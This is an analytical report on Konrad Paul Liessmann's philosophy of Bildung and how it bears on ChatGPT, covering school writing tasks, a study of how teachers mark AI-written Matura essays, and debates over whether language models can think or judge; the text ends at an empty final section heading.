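# Konrad Paul Liessmann on ChatGPT, Writing and Education

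## Who is Konrad Paul Liessmann, and what does he mean by Bildung?

Konrad Paul Liessmann is an Austrian philosopher and essayist, born in Villach in 1953, who has spent much of his career criticising the reform of schools and universities. His first big book on the subject came out sixteen years before the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT is a chatbot built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text by predicting what comes next. It can write most of what schools ask pupils to write. Liessmann's remarks on such machines are easier to assess with an understanding of Bildung, the idea by which he judges schools. Bildung means the forming of a person through engagement with knowledge and culture, as distinct from training for a practical purpose.

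Liessmann passed the Matura, the Austrian school-leaving examination, in 1971 and studied German, history and philosophy at the University of Vienna. From 2011 he held a chair there in the methods of teaching philosophy and ethics. He formally retired in 2018 but kept teaching under a special contract until the end of 2020. Many Austrians know him for his work outside the university. According to the biographical note to his audio episode *Knowledge, ignorance, half-truth*, he was academic director of the Philosophicum Lech, an annual philosophy conference in an Alpine resort, from 1997 to 2023. He has co-directed it since 2024. He wrote a column for the Swiss daily Neue Zürcher Zeitung from 2016 to 2020 and then one for the Wiener Zeitung, and he is a regular guest on Swiss television's *Sternstunde Philosophie*. His books cover Kierkegaard, Marx, kitsch and the aesthetics of everyday things.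 The book most relevant to this report, *Theorie der Unbildung* ("Theory of Unbildung"), came out in 2006 and had reached its fifteenth printing by the end of 2007.

### Bildung, half-education and Unbildung

The idea of Bildung that Liessmann defends goes back to Wilhelm von Humboldt, the Prussian scholar and official whom German speakers still associate with the research university. Around 1793 Humboldt called Bildung the last task of our existence and described it as tying the self to the world in the "most general, liveliest and freest interplay". In *Theorie der Unbildung*, Liessmann (2006) quotes these lines to counter the common complaint that Humboldt wanted pupils to turn away from the world. Liessmann points out that Humboldt's scheme includes science, technology and business as means to self-knowledge and freedom, the ends that give knowledge its meaning.

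Humboldt also had a method, which Liessmann calls exemplary learning. Nobody can study every form that human life has taken, so a pupil should study one culture closely. Humboldt chose ancient Greece because he thought the Greeks had been the first to put the individual at the centre of their art, politics and morals. He also thought their interest in inner beauty would serve as a criticism of an age that cared mostly for outward value and use. Liessmann therefore insists that humanist Bildung meant studying Greek, Latin and the ancient authors, and that general goodwill towards humanity was no substitute. He adds, from Hegel, that art, religion and science make demands that go beyond anyone's private taste. Bildung is then the work of bringing those demands together with what a particular person could become.

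Liessmann acknowledges that no school ever managed this. He draws on the lectures that the young Friedrich Nietzsche gave in Basel in 1872, in which Nietzsche argued that the grammar schools promised a classical Bildung too rare and difficult for them to deliver. Nietzsche distinguished places of Bildung from institutions that serve the necessities of life, and counted every existing school among the latter. Liessmann likes this distinction and the related etymology of "school", which comes from the Greek *scholé*, a pause from work. He also takes from Nietzsche the view that a school should teach the mother tongue, with care for its style and syntax, as well as strict thinking, careful judging and consistent inference. He remarks that people today would call speaking and thinking competences, so when he later objects to that word, he cannot be objecting to abilities as such.

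The second term, half-education (*Halbbildung*), belongs to Theodor W. Adorno, the Frankfurt philosopher, who published a theory of it in 1959. His example was Spinoza's *Ethics*, which readers can't understand without knowing Descartes and what Descartes was responding to. A half-educated reader who lacks this background finds a heap of assertions with no visible logic and keeps a few to quote. Adorno thought the cause was social, because humanist education requires leisure, and people who are told to pursue it without leisure acquire only its outward signs. He wrote that the half-understood is not a first step towards Bildung but its mortal enemy.

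Liessmann applies the Spinoza example to the television quiz *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*, where the question would be whether Descartes, Spinoza, Kant or Hobbes wrote the *Ethics*. A person who had read the book could answer, but it bothers Liessmann that nobody on such a programme can imagine any other question about it. Goethe's *Faust* and a film star's latest affair count equally, and a contestant with luck knows what the host happens to ask.

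Liessmann calls this condition Unbildung. He uses the word, which sounds like ignorance, for a state in which people may produce, manage and test knowledge intensively but no longer aim at Bildung. In his shortest definition, it means giving up the wish to understand at all. Under half-education, people still looked up to the ideal, even though they fell short of it. Grammar schools that drilled the canon by rote at least taught it, and teachers who replaced Goethe's *Werther* with a modern retelling, or a history lesson with a trip to *Schindler's List*, still hoped to rescue something. Liessmann argues that under Unbildung no ideal remains to fall short of. He sees the telling sign in the reaction to PISA, a test of fifteen-year-olds that the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs about every three years. After Austria and Germany did poorly in it, doing better next time became the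 purpose of education policy.

The scheme is sharp, but it has a weakness that runs through the whole book. Liessmann judges present-day schools by a standard that, on his own account, past schools never met. When he considers this objection, he quips in Hegel's manner that this is so much the worse for reality. That reply is fair if the ideal is only meant as a guide, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether things have got worse. He does claim that general knowledge is shrinking at breathtaking speed, but he supports this with impressions rather than measurements, citing politicians' gaps in historical knowledge and the triumph of opinion journalism. He is more careful about the class that once carried Bildung, the educated bourgeoisie of the nineteenth century. He writes that it kept its culture exclusive while expecting the whole country to look up to it, and that some of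 its members plundered the classics for quotations.

### The quarrel over competences

In 2014 Liessmann followed the theory with a polemic about practice, *Geisterstunde* ("Witching Hour"). He again attacked PISA, along with popular education experts such as Richard David Precht and Gerald Hüther, whose proposals he thought would worsen the problems they complained about. He also attacked competence orientation, the practice of planning and testing teaching by what pupils can do rather than by the content they have studied. The Austrian education minister Claudia Schmied had promoted this approach.

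Competence orientation has a clear attraction. In a lecture to teachers of German in Bratislava in July 2016, *Die Sprache der Bildungsreform*, Liessmann (2018) describes, with some sarcasm, its promise that usable abilities will replace dead knowledge, that nobody will learn anything useless, and that schools will at last be able to measure pupils' abilities on graded levels and compare the results. One can also argue that it is fairer. If a school writes down beforehand what a pupil should be able to do, the pupil, the parents and the next school can all check whether the pupil can do it, and a mark depends less on one teacher's taste or on the number of books at home.

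Liessmann starts with the definition of competence that the psychologist Franz Weinert (whom he calls Erich) wrote for the OECD. Weinert defines a competence as the cognitive abilities and skills a person needs to solve particular problems, together with the motivation, will and social readiness to use the solutions successfully and responsibly in varying situations. Liessmann notices that this definition includes attitudes but not knowledge or curiosity. A school that tests competences therefore also tests a pupil's inner willingness. This doesn't surprise him, because he traces the idea to the workplace, where firms had developed such tests to get the best use out of their staff.

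The definition also implies that everything pupils learn must help solve problems, and so must appear as something they do, and that a solution counts only if somebody can apply it. Liessmann argues that this leaves no room for lessons in which pupils discover that something they took for granted is a problem, possibly one without a solution, though such lessons are a large part of a philosophy teacher's job.

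He also thinks the order of learning is backwards. He quotes a 2012 text in which Gaitsch writes that nobody ever became interested in a philosophy of life merely to exercise their skill in argument. On this view, people become fascinated by a subject and develop the abilities they need to pursue it. I would call this the best point in the lecture if it held for every subject, but it fits poetry or metaphysics much better than swimming, spelling or a foreign language, where people often practise the skill long before anything fascinates them.

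Liessmann finds that actual curricula don't deliver the measurement they promise. By his count, the Swiss *Lehrplan 21* listed some 4,500 competences, including that pupils can direct their attention to the person speaking. He assigns them all to primary school, but the curriculum runs from kindergarten to the ninth year, so the number is a little less excessive than he suggests. He also finds the same verbs at every age. Primary pupils and school-leavers alike "reflect" on their relation to language, and each teacher has to decide what counts as reflecting well enough. If he is right about that, the paperwork grows without providing the comparability that was supposed to justify it.

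This weakens the fairness argument, but only where the standards are vague. The objection mostly doesn't apply to a school that names the text, sets the task and publishes the marking criteria. Liessmann is less helpful on who acquires Bildung when nobody sets standards. In *Akademische Bildung*, a speech to new doctoral graduates in Vienna, he says that educated judgement depends on individuality, chance, experience and encounters, and that no test can establish it. That may be true, but a child from a house full of books has more of those encounters. Adorno's point about leisure, which Liessmann repeats in the preface to his own book, counts against him here.

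### University study and training for a job

The graduation speech also shows what he expects of a university. German politicians had been losing their doctorates over plagiarism, and Liessmann observed that in the age of Google and copy-and-paste, faking intellectual work takes a few mouse clicks. He did not blame weak character alone. If politicians define a degree as job training, he argued, it is hard to see why anyone should care about the scholarly quality of a thesis, since the employer wants a controller or a journalist, not a research assistant. He granted that studies must prepare people for a profession, but he thought graduates should also know what science is and that its results are provisional, understand that history could have gone otherwise, and have a trained feeling for language, beauty and what a situation calls for.

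Liessmann now takes a harder line. Sichrovsky (2026) interviewed him in *Philosoph Konrad Paul Liessmann*, published in the Austrian magazine NEWS on 22 June 2026, during protests against cuts to the science budget. Liessmann did not join the protests. He said that a government may touch any budget, and that universities could save on rectors' salaries, oversized press departments and the administration that came with the Bologna reform, which standardised European degrees. He would have preferred a clear division from the start between universities and *Fachhochschulen*, Austria's universities of applied sciences. In his view, the *Fachhochschulen* should teach short practical courses that lead straight to a job, and should not award doctorates. Universities should keep to research and to demanding professions close to it, and need not admit everyone who wants to study something. He also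 complains that Austria has systematically devalued apprenticeships, skilled trades and vocational schools by treating people as if only an academic degree made them count.

According to Sichrovsky's summary, Liessmann thinks teacher training should also move to the *Fachhochschulen*. This is a striking proposal from a man who held a chair in teaching methods. It is also hard to reconcile with his graduation speech, in which he wanted future teachers, too, to have a scholarly education first and a job qualification second.

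### Günther Anders and Promethean shame

Liessmann's thinking about technology owes most to Günther Anders (1902–1992), a German philosopher who spent his later decades in Vienna. The two met regularly in the last ten years of Anders's life. Liessmann organised the first international symposium on him in 1991, published a book about him in 2002 and has chaired the International Günther Anders Society since 2012.

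Anders's best-known idea is Promethean shame, the shame people feel before the perfection of what they have made. In *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man", 1956), he describes visiting an exhibition of new machines in California in 1942 with a friend, who lowered his eyes and hid his hands behind his back. Anders thought the friend felt his body was a clumsy instrument beside the machines, because they had been designed and he had merely been born. Prometheus, who in the myth gave people fire and with it the crafts, would have been proud of such products, but Anders thought modern people had begun to envy theirs.

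In *Theorie der Unbildung*, Liessmann uses a different part of Anders's thought. Humboldt wanted technology to make people freer. Anders objected, in the name of that same freedom, that advanced technology reverses this intention by turning the means into the end that governs everything else. Liessmann calls this objection a vain attempt to save the idea of Bildung. He had made a related point in the Berlin newspaper *Tagesspiegel* in 2001, writing that machines had become small and inconspicuous, that people felt their mobile phones to be almost part of the body, and that the resulting sense of freedom was an illusion that concealed submission. Neither passage is about AI or mentions shame.

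### Where he has spoken about AI

Two of Liessmann's public appearances since late 2022 can be firmly dated. One is a "Philosophical Forum" on artificial intelligence, which he moderated with Barbara Stöckl and the Austrian broadcaster ORF showed on 7 November 2023. The guests included the ethicist Peter G. Kirchschlaeger. The University of Lucerne's notice of the programme, *ORF* (2023), lists questions such as whether AI can decide as well as people can, or better, and what rules it needs. Because Liessmann was moderating, these questions don't establish his own views.

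The other occasion is the NEWS interview of June 2026, where AI comes up once. Liessmann objected to setting one public good against another, and asked Sichrovsky whether he would want to cut culture in favour of science on the grounds that AI is the future and nobody needs the opera.

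## What does machine-written text reveal about school writing tasks?

A search for dated statements by Liessmann on what it means that ChatGPT can do school assignments turned up none. He may have addressed the matter in a talk or a column that the search missed. The argument is easy to construct without him, and a critic of competence orientation has an obvious use for it, but nobody should credit Liessmann with it until he makes it. It runs as follows:

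1. A school writing task prescribes a form and a list of points that the text must cover.
2. Teachers give good marks to texts that have the form and cover the points.
3. A language model can write such a text, although it has no thoughts of its own.
4. So the task never required a thought of the pupil's own.

The argument depends heavily on the remark that a model has no thoughts, which not everyone would accept. Even if the remark is true, the conclusion about pupils rests on evidence about a machine trained on more text than anyone could read. A pocket calculator divides without understanding division, but a child who divides on paper usually has to understand something. At most, then, the argument shows that a teacher can't tell from the finished text whether anybody thought, which is still a problem for an exam in which teachers mark finished texts.

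### How the German Matura works

Candidates in the written German exam have to write in prescribed forms called text types, such as the discussion, the commentary or the opinion speech. The education ministry publishes a catalogue of them. Every task includes at least one text to read first and sets a word range. The instructions use verbs such as "name", "explain" or "take a position" to specify what candidates should do with the text.

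Teachers mark the result with the same grid for all text types. Schicker and Akbulut (2023), in *ChatGPT*, list its criteria under four headings: content, structure, style and correctness. Under content, teachers check whether the candidate followed the instructions, understood the source text and got the facts right. They also judge how deeply the candidate dealt with the subject and, under style, look for variety and independent wording, so the grid leaves room to reward more than form and coverage. They combine these judgements into one mark from 1 (very good) to 5 (fail).

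The discussion (*Erörterung*), in which the writer weighs arguments on a disputed question and reaches a conclusion, is the text type most easily criticised as formulaic. Schicker and Akbulut cite the writing researcher Helmuth Feilke's remark that nobody writes discussions outside school. Pupils therefore have no real-life examples to learn from and depend on textbooks, which often give them a rigid pattern of thesis, arguments for and against, and verdict. Feilke objects that separating the two sides so strictly cuts off the part of the work in which a writer forms an opinion.

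Even a pupil's concluding verdict can be a formality. In Winkler's 2003 study, pupils reported that they mostly tried to end with an opinion they thought the teacher would like. In online forums that Feilke quoted in 2008, pupils advised one another that a bit of personal opinion is always good. These reports predate ChatGPT by many years and are better evidence for the charge than anything a chatbot writes, because they concern what pupils do.

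### A practice task about ChatGPT

*Revolution am Arbeitsmarkt* (Hörbinger, Moser and colleagues, 2025) is a Matura practice worksheet about ChatGPT from the Austrian school publisher öbv. Pupils have to discuss an article from the daily Der Standard of 2 January 2023, for which the journalist Helmut Spudich had asked ChatGPT how AI would change work. In 540 to 660 words, they have to name the article's central themes, explain the good and bad effects that ChatGPT listed, connect these with Spudich's own remarks, and take a position on his view of how AI will change the labour market.

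Pupils can name the themes by finding them in the article and rewording them. The instruction to explain the effects already sorts them into positive and negative, so pupils have an outline for a for-and-against text before they read the article. Connecting ChatGPT's list with Spudich's remarks is harder, because pupils must notice where the journalist agrees, doubts or adds something, but the article contains both the list and the remarks. Only the position has to come from the pupil. Even there, a pupil can get by with saying that the technology brings opportunities and risks and that everything depends on how people use it, which would fit almost any invention. A pupil who gives the three instructions equal space has about 200 words for the position.

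The instructions don't tell pupils to consider what a forecast by ChatGPT is worth, though this may be the most interesting question about the article. The program continues text in a likely way, yet pupils are to explain its list of effects much as they would explain an expert's. A good pupil could bring this up when judging Spudich's view. A pupil writing in late 2026 could also compare an assessment from January 2023 with what has happened since. The worksheet therefore leaves room for thought but doesn't require much of it, which supports a weaker criticism than the claim that such tasks are empty.

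### ChatGPT's texts under the Matura grid

Schicker and Akbulut, of the University of Graz, tested how markers judge such texts. They gave 40 trainee teachers of German two discussions of tooth whitening, both written for the same Matura-style task and presented as learners' texts. ChatGPT 3.5, a model several generations behind those of 2026, wrote one, and a trainee teacher wrote the other. The markers were on average in their ninth semester, and four already taught German in a school. They used the Matura grid and added a mark for how typical each text was of its type.

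ChatGPT's text received an average of 2.25 and the human text 2.34, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ChatGPT's largest lead was in typicality, at 2.28 against 2.50, but this was not significant either. When the researchers revealed ChatGPT's involvement afterwards, all 40 participants said they would not have noticed it.

The near-equal marks are weaker evidence than they seem. Schicker and Akbulut chose the human text partly because they thought it was about as good as ChatGPT's, so a similar result was likely from the start. They also used only one text of each kind, and no school pupil wrote either, so the study can't show how ChatGPT compared with an ordinary Matura candidate.

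In their written comments, 26 markers complained that ChatGPT's text took no clear position. It first favoured whitening for people who dislike the colour of their teeth, then urged caution, and finally left everyone to weigh the advantages and disadvantages themselves. The trainee teacher had concluded that whitening costs too much or does too much harm, and that people should accept their own smile. But the other 14 markers apparently found ChatGPT's balance acceptable, and some of them thought the trainee's text too opinionated to be a discussion. If markers can't agree on whether a discussion needs a position, a pupil can reasonably risk not taking one.

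According to Schicker and Akbulut's analysis, the trainee teacher stayed closer to the source article than ChatGPT did in content, structure and wording, so the human text was less independent in those respects.

ChatGPT's text also never mentioned the article it was discussing, and it copied one sentence almost word for word. Schicker and Akbulut note that on a strict reading of the ministry's guidance, the missing reference could have meant a fail. Nineteen markers noticed the omission, yet the average mark was still a "good". This counts against the simple version of the argument, because the text was marked well without meeting the prescribed requirements.

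First impressions also swayed the markers. The 18 who disliked the chatty language of the human text gave ChatGPT's text higher marks in every category, while the other 22 preferred the human text in almost every category. Schicker and Akbulut suspect a halo effect, in which one conspicuous feature influences the judgement of everything else. The experiment is therefore evidence about marking at least as much as about the task.

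Other tests from 2023 used a wider range of tasks. According to Schicker and Akbulut, Der Standard had teachers mark ChatGPT's answers to several Matura tasks. ChatGPT wrote a 250-word English blog post without difficulty. The teachers found its German commentary on climate protests convincing in structure and content but "a little too well-behaved", because it lacked an interesting opening and any rhetorical edge. Its interpretation of a song lyric was poor. It took the names of poetic metres, such as dactyl and iamb, for allusions to plants, and made other mistakes that would be unusual for a final-year pupil. Pupils' representatives also gave ChatGPT the previous year's Matura, and it passed German, mathematics and English with average to weak marks.

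In early 2023, ChatGPT's results depended to some extent on the kind of task. It did well when the form was fixed and badly when it had to interpret a poem, so a teacher could have used it as a rough test of whether a task was formulaic.

### Does a machine's success show that a task was empty?

David Wohlhart, a teacher who develops learning software, read the Matura result differently. He told the Kleine Zeitung (2023) that an AI's ability to solve such questions shows how far the technology has come. Both readings fitted the evidence in 2023, but Wohlhart's fits it better now. A model's success shows that a task is empty only if models fail at tasks that do require thought. In 2026, models find proofs that mathematicians had long sought, and nobody could describe that work as filling in a form.

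The Swiss teacher Philippe Wampfler (2026) makes a similar point about everyday schoolwork in *Sinnvolles Lernen in Zeiten von KI*. Whenever pupils have to turn texts into other texts, he writes, AI tools now produce better results than most people could. He reports that teachers are having to give up lessons they refined for years. He thinks these lessons stopped working because pupils can now take a shortcut and never acquire the ability the lessons were meant to build, not because the lessons were bad.

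The older results are still partly relevant because a weak model achieved them. GPT-3.5's ability to get a "good" for a discussion is still evidence about discussions as a task, or about the people marking them. But anyone who wants to make the charge against a task set today has to examine the task itself, including what the instructions require and what markers reward.

Formulaic tasks can also be defended on the grounds that beginners may need to learn a set form before they can depart from it. There is some evidence for this. Schicker and Akbulut refer to meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, showing that model texts and explicit teaching about text types improve pupils' writing. In *Ein Update für schulische Leistungsbeurteilungen*, Missomelius (2024) describes how pupils who hand such work to a machine stand to lose practice in stating a thought clearly, showing several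 points of view and building a logical argument. They need the same abilities to judge other people's texts. On this view, it hardly matters if yet another discussion of tooth whitening contains nothing new, since the task is meant to develop the pupil's abilities.

Missomelius still wants teachers to redesign homework, because digital tools can easily produce the essays and summaries that teachers usually set. Swertz (2024), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Hausaufgaben*, replies that the opportunities for cheating barely exist and are mostly harmless. He opposes changing what schools do for the benefit of technology companies. Even if he is too optimistic about cheating, a machine's ability to do an exercise is not by itself a reason to abandon it.

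However, the defence of set forms is much more convincing for a fourteen-year-old's practice piece than for the Matura. By the end of school, someone ought to check whether candidates can write without the pattern, and an exam they can do well in by following it throughout doesn't check that. No reply by Liessmann turned up to either this defence or the point about newer models.

### Does it matter who wrote a text?

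If readers can't tell a machine's text from a person's, they may wonder whether they should care about the difference. The media scholar Hannes Bajohr and the novelist Nina George argued about this in *Killt ChatGPT den Deutschaufsatz?* (2025), a conversation with Petra Paterno. Both had a stake in the question. Bajohr had published *(Berlin, Miami)*, a novel he had a language model generate, largely without stepping in to make the plot coherent. George had learned in 2023 that her books were in a data set for training language models, though nobody had asked her.

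Bajohr and George agree on more than the set-up suggests, and neither expects AI to make authors superfluous. Bajohr holds that a machine can't produce art because it can't perform the act of self-empowerment involved in declaring something art. George argues that a novelist constantly reflects on what is already on the page, reaches new insights while writing and takes responsibility for the characters and the language. Bajohr objects that not all literature comes from self-reflection and original ideas, and points to sonnets, haiku and Dadaist experiments, in which writers follow rules they have imposed on themselves. His examples also support the case for set forms in school, although Matura candidates don't choose their constraints as poets do.

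Bajohr and George disagreed about labelling. Bajohr said that readers can no longer be sure whether a person or a machine wrote an advertisement, a push notification or an instruction manual. He expects such anonymous text to become more common and the difference between human and machine writing to matter less and less, although he doesn't welcome this. George called the difference enormously important and demanded labels. She would exclude books written with AI from prizes, grants, fixed book prices and the reduced rate of VAT. Bajohr thought this unfair to artists who work with machine-generated text.

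On school essays, George recommended more oral exams and handwritten summaries in class. She compared reading and writing to a muscle that weakens without use. Bajohr replied that writing has always been a tool for moving thought outside the head, and that people once protested against the typewriter as dehumanising. Writers put down a thought, look at it and improve it, and he expects them to keep doing so with text generators among their tools. He considers a ban short-sighted and says schools must train the judgement this requires.

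Bajohr's case for indifference to who wrote a text is strongest for texts that somebody needs. The owner of a new dishwasher wants a correct manual and has no reason to care who wrote it. But nobody needs an eighteen-year-old's discussion of tooth whitening. A teacher reads it only to find out what the pupil can do, so it matters a great deal who wrote it. If pupils are to work with text generators, as Bajohr proposes, teachers will have to mark how pupils choose, check and revise, and a finished 600-word text shows very little of that.

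## Can a language model think or judge?

No dated statement turned up in which Liessmann says whether AI thinks, understands or judges. His recorded remarks concern the thinking of the people who use it. The question matters in schools because teachers who let pupils work with a text generator assume that the pupil does the judging and the machine only does the writing. Whether they are right depends partly on what a language model can do.

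### Liessmann at Lech in September 2026

Liessmann's fullest remarks on AI come from the 2026 Philosophicum Lech, which he directed with the Swiss philosopher Barbara Bleisch. Its title was "Betreutes Denken. Die neue Lust an der Unmündigkeit", roughly "Assisted Thinking: The New Pleasure in Immaturity". In his 1784 essay on the Enlightenment, Kant defined *Unmündigkeit* as the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and blamed it on laziness and cowardice. He wrote that people needn't make any effort if they have a book to understand things for them, a pastor to be their conscience and a doctor to choose their diet. According to *Philosophicum Lech fragt nach der neuen Unmündigkeit* (Marte, 2026), the directors wanted to know what Kant's call to think for oneself means when AI often takes over mental work.

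Liessmann and Bleisch opened the conference on 24 September with a staged argument. According to News.at's *Der Wert von Denken und Dissens* (2026), a report by the Austrian news agency APA, Liessmann joked that assisted thinking was no problem for him, since he and Bleisch were the ones who assist. He had supervised hundreds of theses, officially as first or second *Betreuer* (supervisor). More seriously, he warned of a loop at universities in which AI would grade work that students had written with AI. He thought this was systematically undermining people's pride in their own thinking, and that nobody was encouraging critical objection any more. He said people who keep away from AI may be at a disadvantage now but will soon be in great demand as the only ones who can still use it sensibly.

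The local press understood that last remark in different ways. Marte (2026) writes in *Lech ringt um die Grenzen der Mündigkeit* that people who don't surrender to the technology uncritically are in demand. Burtscher (2026) writes in *Kommentar* that people who use less AI are in demand, because they still think for themselves. Avoiding AI, using less of it and using it critically are different pieces of advice. Only News.at quotes Liessmann directly, so its version is the safest to rely on.

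It is also the oddest, because it implies that the people who avoid a tool are the best at using it. That would make sense if using AI well mostly means judging its output, and if people learn to do that without AI, by reading and arguing. But users may also need to know where a particular model tends to go wrong, which would weaken the claim, since they mostly learn this by working with the model.

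According to Burtscher, Liessmann said that students now write most theses with AI and that universities allow it. He called this another form of immaturity and contrasted it with a university in Darmstadt where, he said, professors and students had unanimously decided to do without AI. Burtscher gives no figures for "most", and writing "with AI" can mean anything from using it to correct commas to having it write a whole chapter.

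Liessmann could hold almost any view about machine minds and still give his warning about the loop. Even if the AI wrote an excellent thesis and graded it fairly, the student would have learned little, and no examiner would have engaged with anybody's thoughts.

### The chapter of 2025

Liessmann's chapter "Bildung als Provokation. Über den Umgang mit dem Denken" ("Bildung as Provocation: On Dealing with Thinking") is weak evidence of what he thinks about language models, even if he revised it for print. It appeared in *Zur Zukunft der Bildung*, a collection edited by Großmann (2025) and published by Meiner. But he based it on a lecture he gave at the Technical University of Darmstadt on 7 June 2022, more than five months before ChatGPT came out, and took some of its ideas from a 2017 book.

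According to Großmann's introduction, Liessmann argues in the chapter that an idea of Bildung that starts from the human being rather than from technology must now seem provocative. He wants to keep it anyway, because Bildung should open up experiences, for example through literature, that nobody can count or measure and that change a person's character. He aims for a balance between aesthetic cultivation and scientific rationality, in the spirit of the eighteenth-century Berlin philosopher Moses Mendelssohn.

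Großmann's summary doesn't define thinking, but it suggests that Liessmann would find the value of thinking in how it changes the person who does it. If reading a novel matters because it changes the reader, even an excellent summary of the novel is no substitute, whoever or whatever wrote it. Even a model that really thought would not help, because its thinking would not change the pupil. This is an inference from Großmann's short summary, but it agrees with what Liessmann said at Lech.

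In the introduction, Großmann also makes a much stronger claim, which is his alone. He writes that people sharpen their judgement by searching for the word that fits the matter, and that the freedom and creativity of this search don't exist where generative AI dominates. He also asks whether people who thoughtlessly submit to AI are heading for a new immaturity, and quotes Kant's passage about the book, the pastor and the doctor. The resemblance to the Lech programme is obvious, but it doesn't show that Liessmann shares Großmann's view of generative AI.

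### What it means to decide as well as a person

The same caution applies to the television forum of November 2023, which Liessmann co-moderated. According to the University of Lucerne, one question was whether AI can decide as well as people. Only one guest's general position is easy to find, that of the ethicist Peter G. Kirchschläger. In *Peter G. Kirchschläger*, Kromp (2026) introduces him as someone who wants a UN authority to regulate AI, demands classrooms without AI and warns that technology companies want to control humanity. These are his positions three years later, so they don't show what he said on the programme.

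The programme's question about deciding is ambiguous. A navigation system decides as well as a taxi driver if the passenger arrives just as quickly. Hardly anyone would be satisfied with that standard for a court, where the defendant also wants reasons and somebody to appeal against. When people say that a machine can't really think or decide, they may mean any of the following:

- **Results:** a machine can't produce certain things, such as an original proof or a good interpretation of a poem.
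- **Understanding:** a machine may produce them, but it doesn't grasp what they mean.
- **Responsibility:** a machine can't answer for a judgement, even a correct one.

If someone says that no machine will ever do a certain thing and a machine then does it, they can easily switch to saying that the machine doesn't understand what it did. That may be true, but it is a different claim from the one they first made.

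### Results

The claim about results is empirical, and evidence from mathematics has refuted it. In July 2024 the AI laboratory Google DeepMind tested its program AlphaProof on that year's problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AlphaProof combines a language model with a search for proofs. After people had translated the six problems into a formal language, it solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A computer checked every step of the proofs.

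The people who set the problems knew the answers, but AlphaProof had to find its proofs without those answers. AI systems have gone much further in mathematics since. It is no longer plausible that they only rearrange what people have already written.

A defender of the humanities could reply that mathematics is a special case. AlphaProof can try thousands of approaches because a program can check whether a proof is correct, and no program can do this for an interpretation of Kafka. This is a fair reason not to infer literary ability from mathematical ability, but it gives little reason to predict that models will never interpret Kafka well. ChatGPT's botched reading of a song lyric in 2023 showed the limits of one early model, and anyone who bases an argument about Bildung on such limits has to keep checking whether they still exist.

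### Understanding

The Olympiad proofs do not settle whether AlphaProof understood what it was doing. The program that checked them applied fixed rules to each step, and nobody thinks it knows what a number is. A proof can therefore be checked and found correct without the checker understanding it.

Finding a proof is harder to dismiss. There are far too many possible steps for a program to succeed by trying them blindly, so AlphaProof must have had some way of telling promising approaches from hopeless ones. Most people would call this understanding if a mathematician did it. Whether the word fits a machine depends on what they mean by it. If it means using a concept correctly in new cases, explaining it and noticing mistakes, then current models understand a good deal. If it also means consciously experiencing a thought, then no proof a model finds could show that it understands.

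The American philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument against machine understanding in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, the man looks up which characters to send back, and his answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker. He still doesn't understand a word, so Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding. Critics replied that the whole system of man, book and notes might understand Chinese even if the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the book and would then be the whole system, but he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

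Alan Turing, the British mathematician, answered a related objection in 1950. He argued that if the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. In practice, people politely assume that everyone thinks. This is a good reply to anyone who is certain that machines don't think, but it doesn't show that they do. People also have evidence beyond conversation that other people think, because they share a kind of body and a way of life.

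Adorno's half-educated reader could quote Spinoza without understanding him, and a teacher would find this out by asking a follow-up question. Current models can usually answer follow-up questions too. They may still understand nothing in Searle's sense, but a teacher can no longer show this by questioning them.

### Judgement and responsibility

Kant argued that judgement can't consist only of following rules. A rule doesn't specify which cases it covers. If deciding that required a second rule, applying the second would require a third, and so on without end. At some point a person has to see that a case belongs under a rule. Kant remarked that a doctor or a judge can know many excellent rules and still blunder when applying them. He concluded that people can practise judgement but can't be taught it as a doctrine. Großmann cites a recent proposal in this tradition from Peter-André Alt,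 a former president of the Free University of Berlin, who wants universities to make judgement their goal now that digital technology and AI have made knowledge widely available.

Kant's argument is less convincing against language models than it might seem, even though computers do nothing but follow rules. The models learned to tell which cases are alike from an enormous number of examples, not from rules written by their programmers, and Kant himself thought that examples sharpen people's judgement. If judging only means placing a case correctly where no written rule settles it, a model may well be able to do it.

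But people usually expect more from someone who judges. A teacher who fails a Matura candidate has to give reasons, listen to objections and change the mark if it was wrong. A model can do all of this to some extent, but it can't owe the candidate anything or lose its job over the mistake, and the candidate's parents will complain to the school. This has little to do with intelligence, just as being brilliant doesn't allow a twelve-year-old to sign a lease.

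Better models won't change this by themselves. A legislature could in theory make AI systems liable for their decisions, but it is hard to see what punishing a program would achieve unless something mattered to it. So here the claim about responsibility does depend on whether machines can have minds.

Keeping a person formally responsible isn't enough either. In Liessmann's loop, a professor might sign off on an AI's proposed grade without reading the thesis. The student could complain to the professor, but the professor would not have judged the work.

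### Markus Gabriel's opposing view

The Bonn philosopher Markus Gabriel expects much more of machines in moral matters. After a three-hour debate at the philosophy festival phil.Cologne in June 2026, the Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger published Bos's report *„Kant war ein Schwachkopf“* ("Kant was an imbecile"), with a headline saying that Gabriel wants to leave moral questions to AI. In *Philosoph Markus Gabriel*, Frank's interview with him for the same newspaper, he says that AI can improve people's moral judgement and make them better human beings, although he also wants limits on the technology. He calls AI systems more efficient than people can ever hope to be.

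Someone who leaves moral questions to AI stops judging. This is nearly the opposite of using AI to improve one's judgement, which still leaves the person to decide. Efficiency is also a doubtful reason to use AI here, because a quick verdict isn't necessarily just.

A better case for the milder position starts from the fact that people judge badly when they are tired, favour their friends, or forget facts that don't suit them. A model's reply could include the forgotten fact, a description of the dispute as the other side sees it, or a question about whether the user would say the same if the roles were reversed. The trainee teachers in Graz who let a chatty tone lower their marks for everything else might have benefited from such a question. Gabriel doesn't make this argument himself, but it would suit his long-held view that some moral statements are true whatever anyone thinks of them,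 because if moral questions have right answers, help in finding them is welcome from any source.

A mathematician can check an AI's proof without trusting the AI, but a person who asks for moral advice has to assess it with the same judgement that needed improving. Someone who judges poorly may accept bad advice because it is well phrased, or reject good advice because it is unwelcome. AI would then be most useful to people who already judge fairly well. Liessmann similarly expects that only people who have kept their distance from AI will be able to use it sensibly.

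## Why should pupils still read and write for themselves, and what should schools do?

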